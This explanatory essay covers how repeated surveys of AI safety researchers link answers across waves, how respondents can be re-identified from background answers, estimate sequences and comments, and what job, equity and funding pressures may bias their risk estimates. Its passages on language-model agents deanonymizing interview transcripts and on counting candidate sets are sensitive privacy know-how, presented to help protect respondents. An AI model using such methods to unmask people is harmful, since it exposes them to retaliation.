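# Anonymity, identifiability and candor in repeated surveys of AI safety researchers and other small expert groups

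## Why a repeated survey of a small field needs to know who answered

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Nobody can measure the chance of the worst outcomes directly, so several groups have asked researchers for their own judgment, usually as a *risk estimate*, which is the probability a respondent gives for a stated bad outcome from AI. For the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how likely it was that advanced AI would turn out extremely bad for humanity in the long run, and gave human extinction as an example. The median answer was 5%. A quarter of the respondents gave 0%, and nearly half gave 10% or more.

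The median had also been 5% in 2016, when AI Impacts first ran the survey. The equal medians do not show that opinion stayed the same for six years, because AI Impacts drew the 2022 respondents mainly from a new list of authors. Even if the same people had answered both times, an unchanged median would reveal little about how each person's views had changed.

Suppose 50 of 100 researchers put the risk at 10% and the other 50 put it at 30%, for an average of 20%. A year later, the survey team runs a second *wave* (one round of a repeated survey) and again gets 50 answers of 10% and 50 of 30%. Nobody may have changed their mind, or the first 50 may have become more worried and moved to 30% while the other 50 became less worried and moved to 10%, so that every researcher moved by 20 points. The results are identical in both cases, so the team can tell them apart only through *linkage*, which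 means joining the answers each person gave in different waves.

The algebra is short. Let x be a person's first answer and y the second. If the same people answer both waves, the average of y − x equals the average of y minus the average of x, so unlinked answers are enough for the average change. The spread of the individual changes is a different matter:

Var(y − x) = Var(x) + Var(y) − 2 Cov(x, y)

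The covariance expresses how closely a person's two answers go together, and only linked pairs yield it. In the example both variances are 100, in squared percentage points. If nobody moved, the covariance is +100 and the changes have no spread at all. If the two halves traded places, the covariance is −100 and the variance of the changes is 400, a standard deviation of 20 points. (The same term is the source of the statistical gain from linking.)

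A less dramatic case of this comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts by the Forecasting Research Institute. A *panel* puts questions to the same people in several waves. In spring 2026, LEAP's eighth wave repeated a question from its first about how large the effect of AI on society would be by 2040, using a scale on which credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results for 264 people who answered both times, some of them experts and some "superforecasters" with an exceptional record of accuracy. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Among all participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than a full point and 11% lowered theirs by as much. Some of this is surely noise, since few people will give the same numbers when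 asked a hard question again nine months later. Still, the two averages alone could not have shown whether forecasts had moved in both directions or drifted generally upward.

Linkage also matters when the average moves, because either changed minds or changed respondents can move it. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the date to which they as a group gave a 50% chance fell from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. But the pool of invited authors had also grown, from two publication venues to six. Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among respondents from the old and new venues, so the wider pool is an unlikely explanation. That comparison does not show how many researchers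 revised their forecasts, or which ones.

### Anonymous, confidential, pseudonymous

To join two answers, a survey team needs something that stays with the person from one wave to the next. This affects privacy, and survey teams use the terms for privacy loosely. Answers are *anonymous* if nobody, including the survey team, can trace them to a person. They are *confidential* if the survey team could trace them but promises not to disclose them. *Pseudonymous* answers are kept under a lasting code instead of a name, and how much this protects people depends on who can connect the code with the name. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, for instance, tells its forecasters that their username keeps them anonymous to other participants. Strictly speaking, this is pseudonymity, because the username hides a forecaster's name from other forecasters but not from whoever keeps the accounts.

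Researchers can come close to strict anonymity. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a pilot study of the AI community, captured neither email addresses nor IP addresses. It reported results only for groups, of at least 30 people in analyses across employers and at least 10 within one employer. But if a team repeats such a survey a year later, it can't link each person's answers across the two rounds unless respondents supply a code themselves.

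Surveys that send personal invitations are rarely anonymous in this sense, mostly for administrative reasons. The team starts with a list of names and addresses, and often sends each person a separate link so that nobody answers twice and the survey does not spread to people outside the list. If it wants to remind only those who have not yet answered, it needs a record of who has. If it pays respondents, someone needs a record of whom to pay. The team can store these records apart from the answers, and can avoid keeping a record for reminders by sending them to everyone, but respondents cannot check which records are kept or how they are stored.

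The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues had most of these features. They found addresses for 20,066 researchers, emailed each a private link, and followed the main round of invitations with four reminders in just over a week. In a pilot, they offered $50 to one group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everybody and paid most people through an outside company. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology lists individual invitations, payment and repeated reminders among the survey's protections against bias in who responds, which is a fair concern when only a seventh of those invited took part. But most of the measures that make a sample more representative also create records of who took part.

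The invitation emails told recipients that the team would anonymize the results. This promise covered what the team would release, but it did not rule out the team itself being able to look up a respondent's answers. A respondent who read "anonymized" as "anonymous" would have assumed more protection than the emails promised.

### How existing surveys linked their respondents

The first attempt to follow individual AI researchers began with the 2016 survey, which had 352 respondents. In 2019 a second team, two of whose members had worked on the earlier survey, wrote to all 352 again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that 84 replied and that, after exclusions, 49 responses could be matched to the same person's 2016 answers. Among these 49, the date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few pairs the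 shift was not statistically significant. A fresh sample of conference authors, surveyed at the same time, gave 2060, against 2058 for the full 2016 sample. The linked comparison therefore suggests that forecasts moved later, while the unlinked one suggests little change, and the panel was too small to determine which is right. The wording also differed between the two 2019 groups. The fresh sample was given a revised definition, while the returning respondents received exactly the questions they had answered in 2016, as a member of the team explained in the discussion of *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022).

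The stored records also included demographic data on all 352 people, so Zhang and colleagues could compare those who came back with those who did not. Of the people who did not return, 29% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 14% of those who did. An anonymous survey can describe who answered the second wave but cannot identify who dropped out after the first. But besides forecasts, the 2019 questionnaire covered immigration preferences and, as *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports, trust and governance in AI. A file that links all these answers to a name is much more sensitive than one that holds only a forecast date for machine intelligence. Zhang and colleagues report that the University of Pennsylvania's review board exempted the study from ethics review. The survey text they print contains no statement about privacy.

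AI Impacts continued the series in 2022 with a "matched panel". It contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave them the same questions they had been randomly assigned before, so somebody must have kept a record of who received which questions. Some of the email addresses came from the files of the two earlier surveys. The published account of the 2022 survey does not state what AI Impacts told respondents about privacy. AI Impacts released an anonymized dataset and, on the same page, thanked more than 200 of the 738 respondents by name. Readers can therefore tell that those people are in the data, although the names are not attached to any answers.

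The 2023 and 2024 surveys asked nearly identical questions. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 1,580 for 2024. The headline comparisons between years use each year's whole sample and do not follow individuals.

LEAP is the only one of these projects designed as a continuous panel from the start. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three waves, which began in June 2025. In those waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answered. The team recruited the experts from lists of highly cited authors, conference papers, contributors to leading AI models and think tank staff, and let invitees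 recommend others. Those who enrolled reported their main affiliation. Each month they answer five or six forecasting questions on an online platform and write out their reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accurate forecasts and good reasoning. The team plans to repeat some questions annually.

This design requires the organizers to know who gave each answer, so that they can pay people per survey and reward forecasts when the outcomes are known years later. The regular contact may also help to keep people in the panel. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% from the first wave to the second but by only 4% from the second to the third, whereas Zhang and colleagues heard from 24% of their participants after three years. LEAP did less well at getting some groups to join, notably staff at leading AI laboratories,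 who made up 18% of the experts invited and 8% of those who responded. Murphy and colleagues mention no promise to respondents about privacy in their account of enrollment, payment and the survey platform. They do mention that several panelists skip questions on which they have inside information, so at least some of them are answering with an employer in mind.

### The size of the field, and an invented survey of it

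None of these projects specifically surveys AI safety researchers. AI Impacts invites authors from across machine learning. In 2023, only 10.3% of respondents said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines was a particular interest, and AI Impacts treats that figure as a rough upper limit on the share who belong to the AI safety community. A survey of that community alone would have far fewer people to invite.

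The exact size of the field is uncertain. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the newest count, estimates about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. The largest technical categories are miscellaneous research, the safety of large language models, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. The non-technical work covers policy, governance and advocacy at 49 organizations. Counting by organization produces errors in both directions. It may miss someone at a large company who works on safety one day a week. It may also include people who work on other things. An employee of one listed institute commented on the analysis that the 25 positions counted there cover a broad range of work, of which perhaps a quarter concerns risk from the most advanced AI.

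A survey invites people rather than full-time equivalents, so the list would include part-time researchers and doctoral students. Allowing for some growth since 2025, 2,000 names is a reasonable guess. Suppose all 2,000 are invited, 800 answer the first wave, and 480 of those answer the second. The first-wave response rate of 40% is optimistic, since AI Impacts obtained 15% and 17%, but a small field with a stake in the result might reach it.

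Even in this favorable case, a team that can't link answers between waves can mistake dropout for a change of opinion. Suppose the 480 who stay gave an average risk estimate of 10% in the first wave and the 320 who leave gave 25%. The first-wave average is then 16%. If nobody changes their mind and nobody new joins, the second-wave average is 10%, and the team would report that concern about AI had fallen by more than a third.

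The organizers of such a survey first need to work out which background questions they can safely ask, since in a field of 2,000 an employer and a job title may be enough to identify one person. They also have to judge what respondents stand to lose if they are identified, and whether the fear of it would distort the answers or keep people away. They then have to choose how to link each person's answers across waves. One option is a *key holder*, a person or body separate from the analysts that keeps the list connecting names to codes. Another is a *self-generated code*, which respondents rebuild in each wave from stable private facts such as the first letters of a parent's name. People misremember and mistype, so with these codes the team can match only 374 of the 480 pairs, or 78%. Each of the other 106 people appears in the data as two different respondents. Cryptographic methods are a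 third option.

After that, the organizers must choose whether to ask for risk estimates directly or use a method that randomly alters some answers, so that no single answer proves anything about the person who gave it. They must also judge whether the remaining matched pairs of responses are enough to detect a meaningful change. Finally, they must decide what to promise respondents and what to publish. They have to make most of these decisions before sending the first invitation. A team that collects its first wave without a way to link each person's answers across waves cannot add one afterwards, and a team that has promised anonymity cannot ethically go back and look for names.

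## Working out who could be identified from their answers

Survey respondents may still be identifiable after their names are deleted from the file of answers. *Re-identification* means working out who gave a set of answers once the name has been removed. It usually relies on *indirect identifiers*, facts such as employer or tenure that do not name a person but narrow down who it could be. The *candidate set* for someone's answers is everyone who, as far as an observer can tell, could have given them. If only one person is in the candidate set, the observer knows who gave the answers.

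A survey team can estimate the size of its candidate sets before sending any invitations. It lists the people who might look at the answers and what each of them already knows, then lists every question whose answer one of those observers could also find out some other way. For each combination of answers to those questions, it counts how many people in the field fit. The team can get most of the information for this count from the invitation list and public staff pages.

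### Who might look, and what they already know

The survey team knows the most. If it sent out private links or paid people by name, its own candidate sets may have one member each, however few background questions it asks. (Scrambling the email addresses with a standard formula changes little, because anyone who holds the invitation list can scramble the same addresses and compare.)

An employer has exact start dates and job titles, and only has to search its own staff. Colleagues know less about dates but more about opinions. They may have heard who took the survey, they know who is usually pessimistic, and they may recognize a favorite phrase in a comment. A colleague who also answered can rule out their own record. The public has only staff pages, publication lists, networking profiles and interviews, but for AI safety researchers those cover nearly all the background information a survey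 would collect.

Mulder (2014), in *Ensuring anonymity in survey panel research*, splits the risk of re-identification into the probability that someone tries to identify respondents and the probability that the attempt succeeds. Most research deals with the second, because the first depends on motives that are hard to estimate. Mulder rated attempts on survey panels as fairly likely because many people have access to the files, which contain a lot of sensitive material. Data on AI safety researchers would probably attract fewer users, but more of them would know the respondents personally.

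### Counting the candidates

Suppose the invented survey of 2,000 people asks for employer (12 options), time in the field (10 bands) and role (4 options). Each combination of answers is a cell, and there are 12 × 10 × 4 = 480 cells. (It is a coincidence that 480 people also answer the second wave.) Dividing the field and the 800 first-wave respondents by the number of cells gives the averages:

| Background questions | Cells | People in the field per cell | Respondents per cell |
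|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | 12 | 167 | 67 |
| Tenure and role | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| Employer and role | 48 | 42 | 17 |
| Employer and tenure | 120 | 17 | 7 |
| All three | 480 | 4 | 1.7 |

The risk of identification comes mainly from combining the answers to all three questions. Knowing only a respondent's employer leaves 167 possible people, and most pairs of answers also leave a reasonable number. An observer with all three answers and a staff directory can narrow a respondent down to about four names, and there are fewer than two respondents per combination of answers.

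The averages also understate the risk of identification, because employers differ in size. Each employer's staff are divided among 40 cells, so an organization with 600 people averages 15 per cell. One with 20 people averages half a person per cell, and if they were spread at random, 62% of them would be alone in their cell. Tenure is uneven too. In a field that has grown quickly, most people are fairly new, so the long-serving researchers, who are often the best known, are in the smallest cells. The team should therefore look at its smallest cells rather than the average.

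Mulder counted how many of the 10,997 current and former members of a Dutch panel gave a combination of answers that nobody else gave. Year of birth and gender together singled out only four people. Adding occupation, type of profession, field of education and income bracket raised the count to 4,258, or 39% of the panel. All of them were among the roughly half of members whose answers were complete, and they made up 80% of that half. Gaps in the other records give some protection, because a record with a blank might also belong to the person an observer is looking for. A count that allows for this, which Mulder considers more realistic, finds fewer people with a unique combination.

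Repeating the questions adds information that no single wave contains. The organizers of the Dutch panel had removed the day and month of birth from the file, but they recorded each member's age every month. Mulder looked for the month in which the age went up, and so narrowed the birthday to one month for 18% of the members and to two possible months for another 80%. In a panel of AI safety researchers, job changes would be more revealing. Hundreds of people may work at each of employers A and B, but perhaps only one moved from A to B between the second wave and the third. Moving from one tenure band to the next would also be revealing, because it shows when someone entered the field to within the gap between two waves.

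### A minimum group size, and its gap

The best-known rule for candidate sets came out of the re-identification of a governor's medical records. In the 1990s a Massachusetts agency shared the medical records of about 135,000 state employees and their relatives with researchers and sold a copy to industry. The records had no names but included ZIP codes, birth dates and genders. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, paid $20 for the Cambridge voter list and looked for the governor, William Weld. Six people on the list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in the ZIP code in his record.

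To prevent this, Sweeney (2002) proposed *k-anonymity*, which requires every combination of indirect identifiers in a file to occur at least k times. An observer who knows all of a person's indirect identifiers, and knows that the person is in the file, then has at best one chance in k of choosing the right record. In the invented survey, if each respondent is equally likely to fall in any of the 480 cells, only about 70 of the 800 share their cell with four or more others. A file with k = 5 would therefore have to drop or blur the background answers of the other roughly 730.

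The rule assumes, as Sweeney states, that whoever holds the data can tell which facts in it also appear elsewhere. If they misjudge this, the file protects people less than the value of k suggests. A hospital can be fairly sure that voter lists contain birth dates but not diagnoses. This is harder to judge for a team surveying AI safety researchers, because a respondent may have also given almost any of their answers in public, including the risk estimate.

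Even with the right indirect identifiers, a large enough group does not protect its members if they all gave the same answer. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues illustrate this in *ℓ-Diversity* with a small hospital table in which every combination of ZIP code area and age group occurs four times. All four patients in their thirties from one area have cancer, so a neighbor who knows that a 31-year-old from that area is in the table can learn his diagnosis without knowing which record is his. They estimate that in a file of 60,000 people in groups of five, with three equally likely diagnoses, everyone would share the same diagnosis in about one group in 81, which would expose about 740 people.

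Opinions about AI are likely to be even easier to infer from group results, because people who work together tend to agree. Suppose a published table sorts estimates into "below 10%" and "10% or more" and shows no group smaller than five. If the field is evenly split and colleagues are no more alike than strangers, on average one in 16 groups of five will be unanimous. If four-fifths of an organization's staff are on the same side, the chance that a group of five of them is unanimous is about one in three. A unanimous result reveals which side everyone in the group is on, even though nobody has been re-identified.

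Machanavajjhala and colleagues add that observers can rule out possibilities. In their hospital example, the neighbor knows that one of two illnesses is rare among people of the patient's nationality and concludes that the patient has the other. Similarly, someone who knows that a colleague signed a public letter about extinction risk can rule out the records with an estimate of zero.

### Alone among the respondents, or alone in the field

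An observer who finds exactly one record that fits a colleague may still have the wrong person, because the colleague may never have taken the survey and the record may belong to someone else with the same employer, role and tenure. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, tested whether this uncertainty gives people plausible deniability and concluded that it does not in files with many facts per person, although organizations that release data have often argued that it does.

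Their calculation needs two numbers: p, the probability that a randomly chosen member of the group has a given combination of characteristics, and n, the size of the group. The likelihood that a person with this combination is the only one is

ξ = (1 − p)^(n−1)

and the likelihood that a match is correct, if the observer picks at random among everybody who fits, is

κ = (1 − (1 − p)^n) / (n p)

A match can be correct even if the person is not unique, since somebody who shares a combination with two others still has a one in three chance of being picked. For Governor Weld, Rocher and colleagues estimated p from census data and found a 58% likelihood that he was unique and a 77% likelihood that the match was correct. If the medical file had also listed his five children, the likelihood of a correct match would have been 99.8%.

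In the invented survey p is 1/480 if the cells are equally full. What n should be depends on the people among whom the observer has to search:

| Group to search | n | Alone in their cell | Average chance of a correct match |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole field | 2,000 | 1.5% | 24% |
| First-wave respondents | 800 | 19% | 49% |
| Respondents to both waves | 480 | 37% | 63% |

An observer who guesses within each occupied cell can expect one correct match per cell, which explains the hit rates in the last column. In the whole field, nearly all 480 cells are occupied, so the rate is about 480 out of 2,000. When cells are unevenly filled, the average rate is lower because more people share a cell with many others, but the risk is higher for people in sparse cells. The table also shows that, apart from its statistical effects, dropout makes the people who stay in a panel easier to identify.

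The first row applies to an observer who doesn't know whether a particular researcher took part, and the other two apply to an observer who knows. Mulder lists three ways an observer could know: the survey covers most of the population, outsiders can find out who is in it (from payments on bank statements, for example), or respondents mention it themselves. Mulder considered the first two very unlikely and the third fairly rare for an ordinary survey panel. All three are normal in a small expert field. Two-fifths of the field answer the invented survey, expert surveys often pay respondents, and AI Impacts thanked more than 200 of its 2022 respondents by name.

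Even the observer who does not know gains a lot from the small size of the field. Mulder used a formula by the statisticians Skinner and Elliot for the chance that an apparently unique match is the right person:

θ = n₁π / (n₁π + 2(1 − π)n₂)

Here π is the share of the population in the file, n₁ is the number of records that are alone in their cell, and n₂ is the number of cells with exactly two records. With all six background characteristics, a match in the Dutch panel had a 0.2% chance of being right, because its 11,000 people are a tiny fraction of the country. In the invented survey, π is 0.4 and the expected counts are about 151 single records and 126 pairs, so the formula gives a 29% chance. A respondent would still have some room to deny a match, but a 29% chance may be enough for a suspicious manager.

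### The estimates identify people too

A respondent's risk estimate is sensitive information that the background questions might expose, but it can also help identify the respondent, and each wave adds another estimate. If respondents choose from a 12-point scale, there are 12 possible answers in the first wave, 144 possible sequences after two waves and 1,728 after three. Suppose the 480 people who answered twice all answer a third time. If every sequence were equally likely, 76% of these people would have a sequence that nobody else had.

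Real sequences are less varied, since people favor round numbers and many will give the same answer each time. Many people will choose 10% in three successive waves, but someone who goes from 5% to 60% and then to 20% will probably be the only one with that sequence. This is a problem for a survey meant to find out who changes their mind, because those people are the easiest to identify.

Background questions also make respondents easier to identify. An employer question with 12 options divides respondents as finely as one more wave on a 12-point scale. In the invented survey, 40 people at an average employer answered both waves, and there are 144 possible pairs of estimates. That is the same ratio as 480 people to 1,728 sequences, so again about three-quarters would give a pair of estimates that no one else at their employer gave.

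An observer can identify someone from a unique sequence of answers only if they know part of it from elsewhere. Some researchers have stated their estimates in interviews or online, though rarely in the exact terms of a survey question, and they may have given a rounded or slightly outdated figure. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used film ratings to measure how much such inaccuracy protects anonymity. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can carry out a task in many steps, received a few ratings by one user and had to find that user among 1,000 drawn from a file that Netflix had released without names. The study deliberately altered the ratings the agent received, giving each an even chance of being off by one star and shifting the dates by up to three weeks.

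Given only two film ratings, an agent based on GPT-5 found the right user 79% of the time and one based on Claude 4.5 did so 53% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for a conventional matching program. With four ratings, both agents reached about 95% or more. Film ratings are only loosely comparable to risk estimates, because a rating also reveals which of thousands of films the user watched, while a point on a 12-point scale carries far less information. But the results suggest that an observer's memory errors offer little protection once there are several estimates to compare.

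### A published table of 44 answers

A 2021 survey illustrates these counts in a very small group. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, invited about 117 people who worked on long-term risk from AI. They belonged to MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, two university research centers and a grant-making foundation, or had recently left OpenAI. Bensinger wrote directly to the MIRI researchers and former OpenAI employees, and the rest received the survey through representatives at their organizations.

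Respondents answered two main questions about how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been. The first gave the cause as humanity doing too little technical AI safety research, and the second as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Respondents could also name their affiliation, tick boxes for technical research and for governance or strategy work, and leave comments. Forty-four people answered within 23 days, a response rate of about 38%, close to the rate assumed for the invented survey.

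Bensinger removed the names, standardized the affiliations, shuffled the rows and published the answers as a table. Each row still had the respondent's two estimates, affiliation, role and comments. An accompanying chart showed each respondent as a point, with a color for the affiliation and a shape for the role. Bensinger left the analysis to others, who could do it because the individual answers were public. Readers can also use those answers to count the people in each group.

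Affiliation was optional, and 27 of the 44 respondents gave one. About 17 of the people invited worked at MIRI, so a row with that affiliation has at most about 17 candidates, or 16 for a colleague who also answered. The other 100 or so invitees came from six groups, also averaging about 17 each. The two boxes allow four combinations (technical, strategy, both, neither), so a group of 17 would average about four people per combination, roughly as many as in a cell of the invented survey. The 17 respondents who left the affiliation blank protected themselves quite well, since each could be any of the 117 invitees not ruled out by the role and comments.

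The estimates are more distinctive than the background answers. Respondents could enter any number, and 35 of the 44 gave a pair of estimates that nobody else gave. The other nine each shared their pair with one or two people, but differed from them in affiliation or role. No two rows are alike, so the table is only 1-anonymous for an observer who knows a respondent's two estimates, affiliation and role.

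Few observers will know both numbers. But in the discussion below the results, a reader who kept a database of published estimates of existential risk compared the survey with about 15 of them, most by people at the same organizations. The reader warned that the questions differed too much for a direct comparison, and those differences would also make it harder to match names to rows. Matching would be easier in a later survey that repeated a well-known question word for word.

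The comments are also unevenly distributed. Bensinger noticed that people with high estimates had written substantially more of them, but he didn't know why. Observers therefore had the most text to help them identify the most alarmed respondents.

### What language models can do with comments

Until recently, tracing a paragraph of free text to its author took either luck or a lot of an investigator's time. The standard test of whether language models have changed this is now a dataset that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2025. It contains 1,250 interviews that an AI interviewer conducted with professionals, including 125 scientists, about their use of AI. Anthropic had redacted some details, but the interviewer had asked the scientists to describe a recent research project from the first idea to the final result, which is a very good indirect identifier.

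Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned at least one published work and had a language model with web search look for that work. The model reported very high confidence in seven cases. Li compared the transcripts with the publications by hand and accepted six of the matches. The paper discussed in the seventh interview was probably still under review. Finding a paper does not always show which of its authors was interviewed, but some of the works were dissertations, which have only one author. An attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

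Li reported the results to Anthropic and suggested withdrawing the interviews, at least for a time. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their transcripts published and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Two other teams examined the same scientists. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) selected 33 who had talked about past research. Their agent gave names for 11 of them. The team judged nine of the names correct and rejected the other two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. Ko and colleagues confirmed six identities but cannot tell whether these are the same six that Li found, because neither side discloses them. In one case, the interviewee had described a research philosophy in nearly the same words as on a public profile.

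These results amount to between 5% and 7% of all 125 scientists. They are all limited because the researchers had to judge their own matches without knowing the true identities. Lermen and colleagues say they cannot fully verify the accuracy.

*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026), the most recent of these studies, covers all 1,250 interviews and takes more care over false matches. In a first pass, the model made a confident suggestion for 124 interviews, but 60 of the suggestions pointed to the dataset itself and three to a business. Wen and Li then repeated the search for the rest, generally accepting a name only if it came up in at least three of four runs, at least twice with high confidence. This left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews, with a higher rate among scientists than in the other groups. Repeating the search removes suggestions that arise by chance, but not mistakes that the model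 makes every time.

To get around the missing identities, Wen and Li also generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves and their work on Reddit. The five best of 15 model setups named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Across all setups, the models confidently and correctly identified an average of 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. This is presumably because an actor shares each credit with a cast, while a professor's publications and affiliation are indexed under one name. AI safety researchers resemble the professors in this respect.

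Masking names helped surprisingly little. Wen and Li used software to mask the names of people, places and organizations in 143 of the interviews where at least one model had already identified the interviewee. At least one of 12 setups still identified the interviewee in 85% of them. The identifying information was in ordinary phrases, such as a role combined with a project and a period of time. Wen and Li point out that these percentages are not estimates for the general public, because everybody in the test had put personal details online.

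None of these rates carries over directly to a survey. A comment on a risk estimate runs to a few sentences and need not mention the respondent's own work, whereas the artificial interviews had eight answers of about 100 words each. In Ko and colleagues' most comparable test, an agent read 30 masked chatbot conversations from a group of at most 12 people and named only one of them. This suggests a lower hit rate for survey comments. But experts in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel write out their reasons every month, which over a year adds up to much more text than an interview.

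However, the models in these studies were searching the open web, while an observer of a small field starts with a list of candidates. Identification is much easier when there are fewer candidates. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, give the example of a method that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000. Their model predicts that it would identify only about 21% in a group of 10,000. Anyone trying to attribute a comment in the invented survey has 2,000 candidates, or 167 if the comment appears next to the name of an employer of average size.

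Models also misidentify people. In some of Wen and Li's tests, the right name was among the search results but the model gave a different answer, and in 82% of those cases the answer was a specific, incorrect person. In a field of 2,000, that person may well be a colleague of the real author, and possibly someone who never took the survey.

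## What AI researchers stand to lose by answering candidly

The risk of being identified, correctly or mistakenly, distorts a survey only if respondents expect identification to harm them. They may then report a number they do not believe, or decline to take part. *Candor* is how closely a respondent's answers match their beliefs. *Sensitivity bias* is the average gap between reported and true answers caused by fear or a wish for approval. In surveys about AI risk, this bias could make reported estimates too high or too low, because researchers have employers, funders and friends who expect different answers.

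AI researchers who answer candidly may lose their jobs, equity or funding, breach a confidentiality agreement, or look foolish to peers. Most of the evidence for these risks is testimony, contracts and signature lists, which can show that researchers are afraid but not by how many percentage points fear shifts their estimates.

### Jobs, shares and contracts

A researcher at a company that builds advanced AI may fear dismissal for putting the chance of catastrophe at 60%, because that estimate reflects badly on the employer's main business. This fear should push estimates down, but some of these companies seem to welcome discussion of the risks. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about AI that could automate AI research for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. All seven who worked at leading AI companies described regular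 discussions at work about where this could lead, and one was impressed that the company's leaders raised the worries themselves. Researchers at such a company may risk little by giving a high estimate and may have to explain a very low one more.

The interviews are weak evidence that people are unafraid, though, because anyone nervous about the subject probably would not have taken part. Of the 182 researchers Field and colleagues invited, 157 did not.

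At an organization that exists to reduce the risk from AI, fear for their jobs would push researchers to give higher estimates of that risk. A researcher there whose estimate has fallen to 1% may have concluded that the work matters less than its donors believe. This pressure is plausible, but there is less testimony about it than about pressure to give lower estimates.

People who leave a company can still have equity to lose. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and that those who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI replied that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It soon dropped the terms and released former employees from the promise unless it was mutual. The case still shows why a survey team should not assume that former employees answer freely.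 Fear of losing equity would lead them to give lower estimates, as it would current staff.

On November 3, 2026, the Washington Post reported on a dispute over similar terms at Google DeepMind. According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which summarizes the Post's report, the contracts forbid DeepMind staff to criticize Google even after they leave. Google had begun to omit the clause from new contracts but had not changed the old ones. It told the Post that it did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), which relies on the same report, adds that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause. One unnamed employee thought that if Google could not enforce the clause, it must be meant to "basically intimidate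 people".

*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from DeepMind in October 2026 over Google's work for the Israeli government and the US military. She had always been prepared to be fired but saw being sued by Google as a different kind of risk. Shortly after she spoke out, a Google executive told the company's UK staff that it would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticized Google.

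The clause was real and at least some staff took it seriously, but it is less clear that it would change anyone's risk estimate. An estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe is not obviously a criticism of Google, and a lawsuit over one number in a survey is hard to imagine. A written comment that blames the risk on the company's haste would be much closer to what the clause covers. In a survey, the clause probably mainly makes comments blander and leads respondents to skip questions about their employers. If it affects the risk estimates at all, it should lower them.

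Confidentiality agreements protect information rather than the company's reputation. An employee who has seen unpublished test results may feel unable to give a risk estimate that reflects them, and may instead answer as a well-informed outsider would. That lowers the estimate if the results are alarming and raises it if they are reassuring.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on November 24, cites more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and some feared executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

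None of the employees who criticized their companies to Mills did so by name. They may have been afraid, or they may have been following an ordinary rule that only the press office talks to journalists. Two dozen sources, not all of them employees, also cannot show how common the view is. The report's account of what people said under their own names is more useful. Anthropic's alignment lead had written publicly in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, and OpenAI's chief executive had promoted a proposal for limits on AI development. People at these companies could evidently express general alarm openly, while the unnamed sources were talking about particular unreleased models and the conduct of particular executives. A survey question about the overall probability of catastrophe is closer to what people say openly, so the downward bias at these two companies may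 be smaller than their contracts suggest.

### Funding and looking foolish

Academics seem to have more to fear from raising the subject at all. A doctoral student told Field and colleagues that anyone who does so risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor described skepticism as part of academic culture, where someone who does not criticize appears not to know enough. A participant who worked at an AI company said that academics felt they could not discuss such scenarios without losing funding, but this evidence is second-hand.

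Both fears would lead academics to give lower estimates. However, finding lower estimates at universities than at AI companies would not show that academics were hiding anything, since they may simply be more skeptical. Researchers who live on grants for AI safety have the opposite incentive, because their funders support the work in the belief that the risk is substantial. In a small field, the person who decides on their next grant may be able to recognize their answers.

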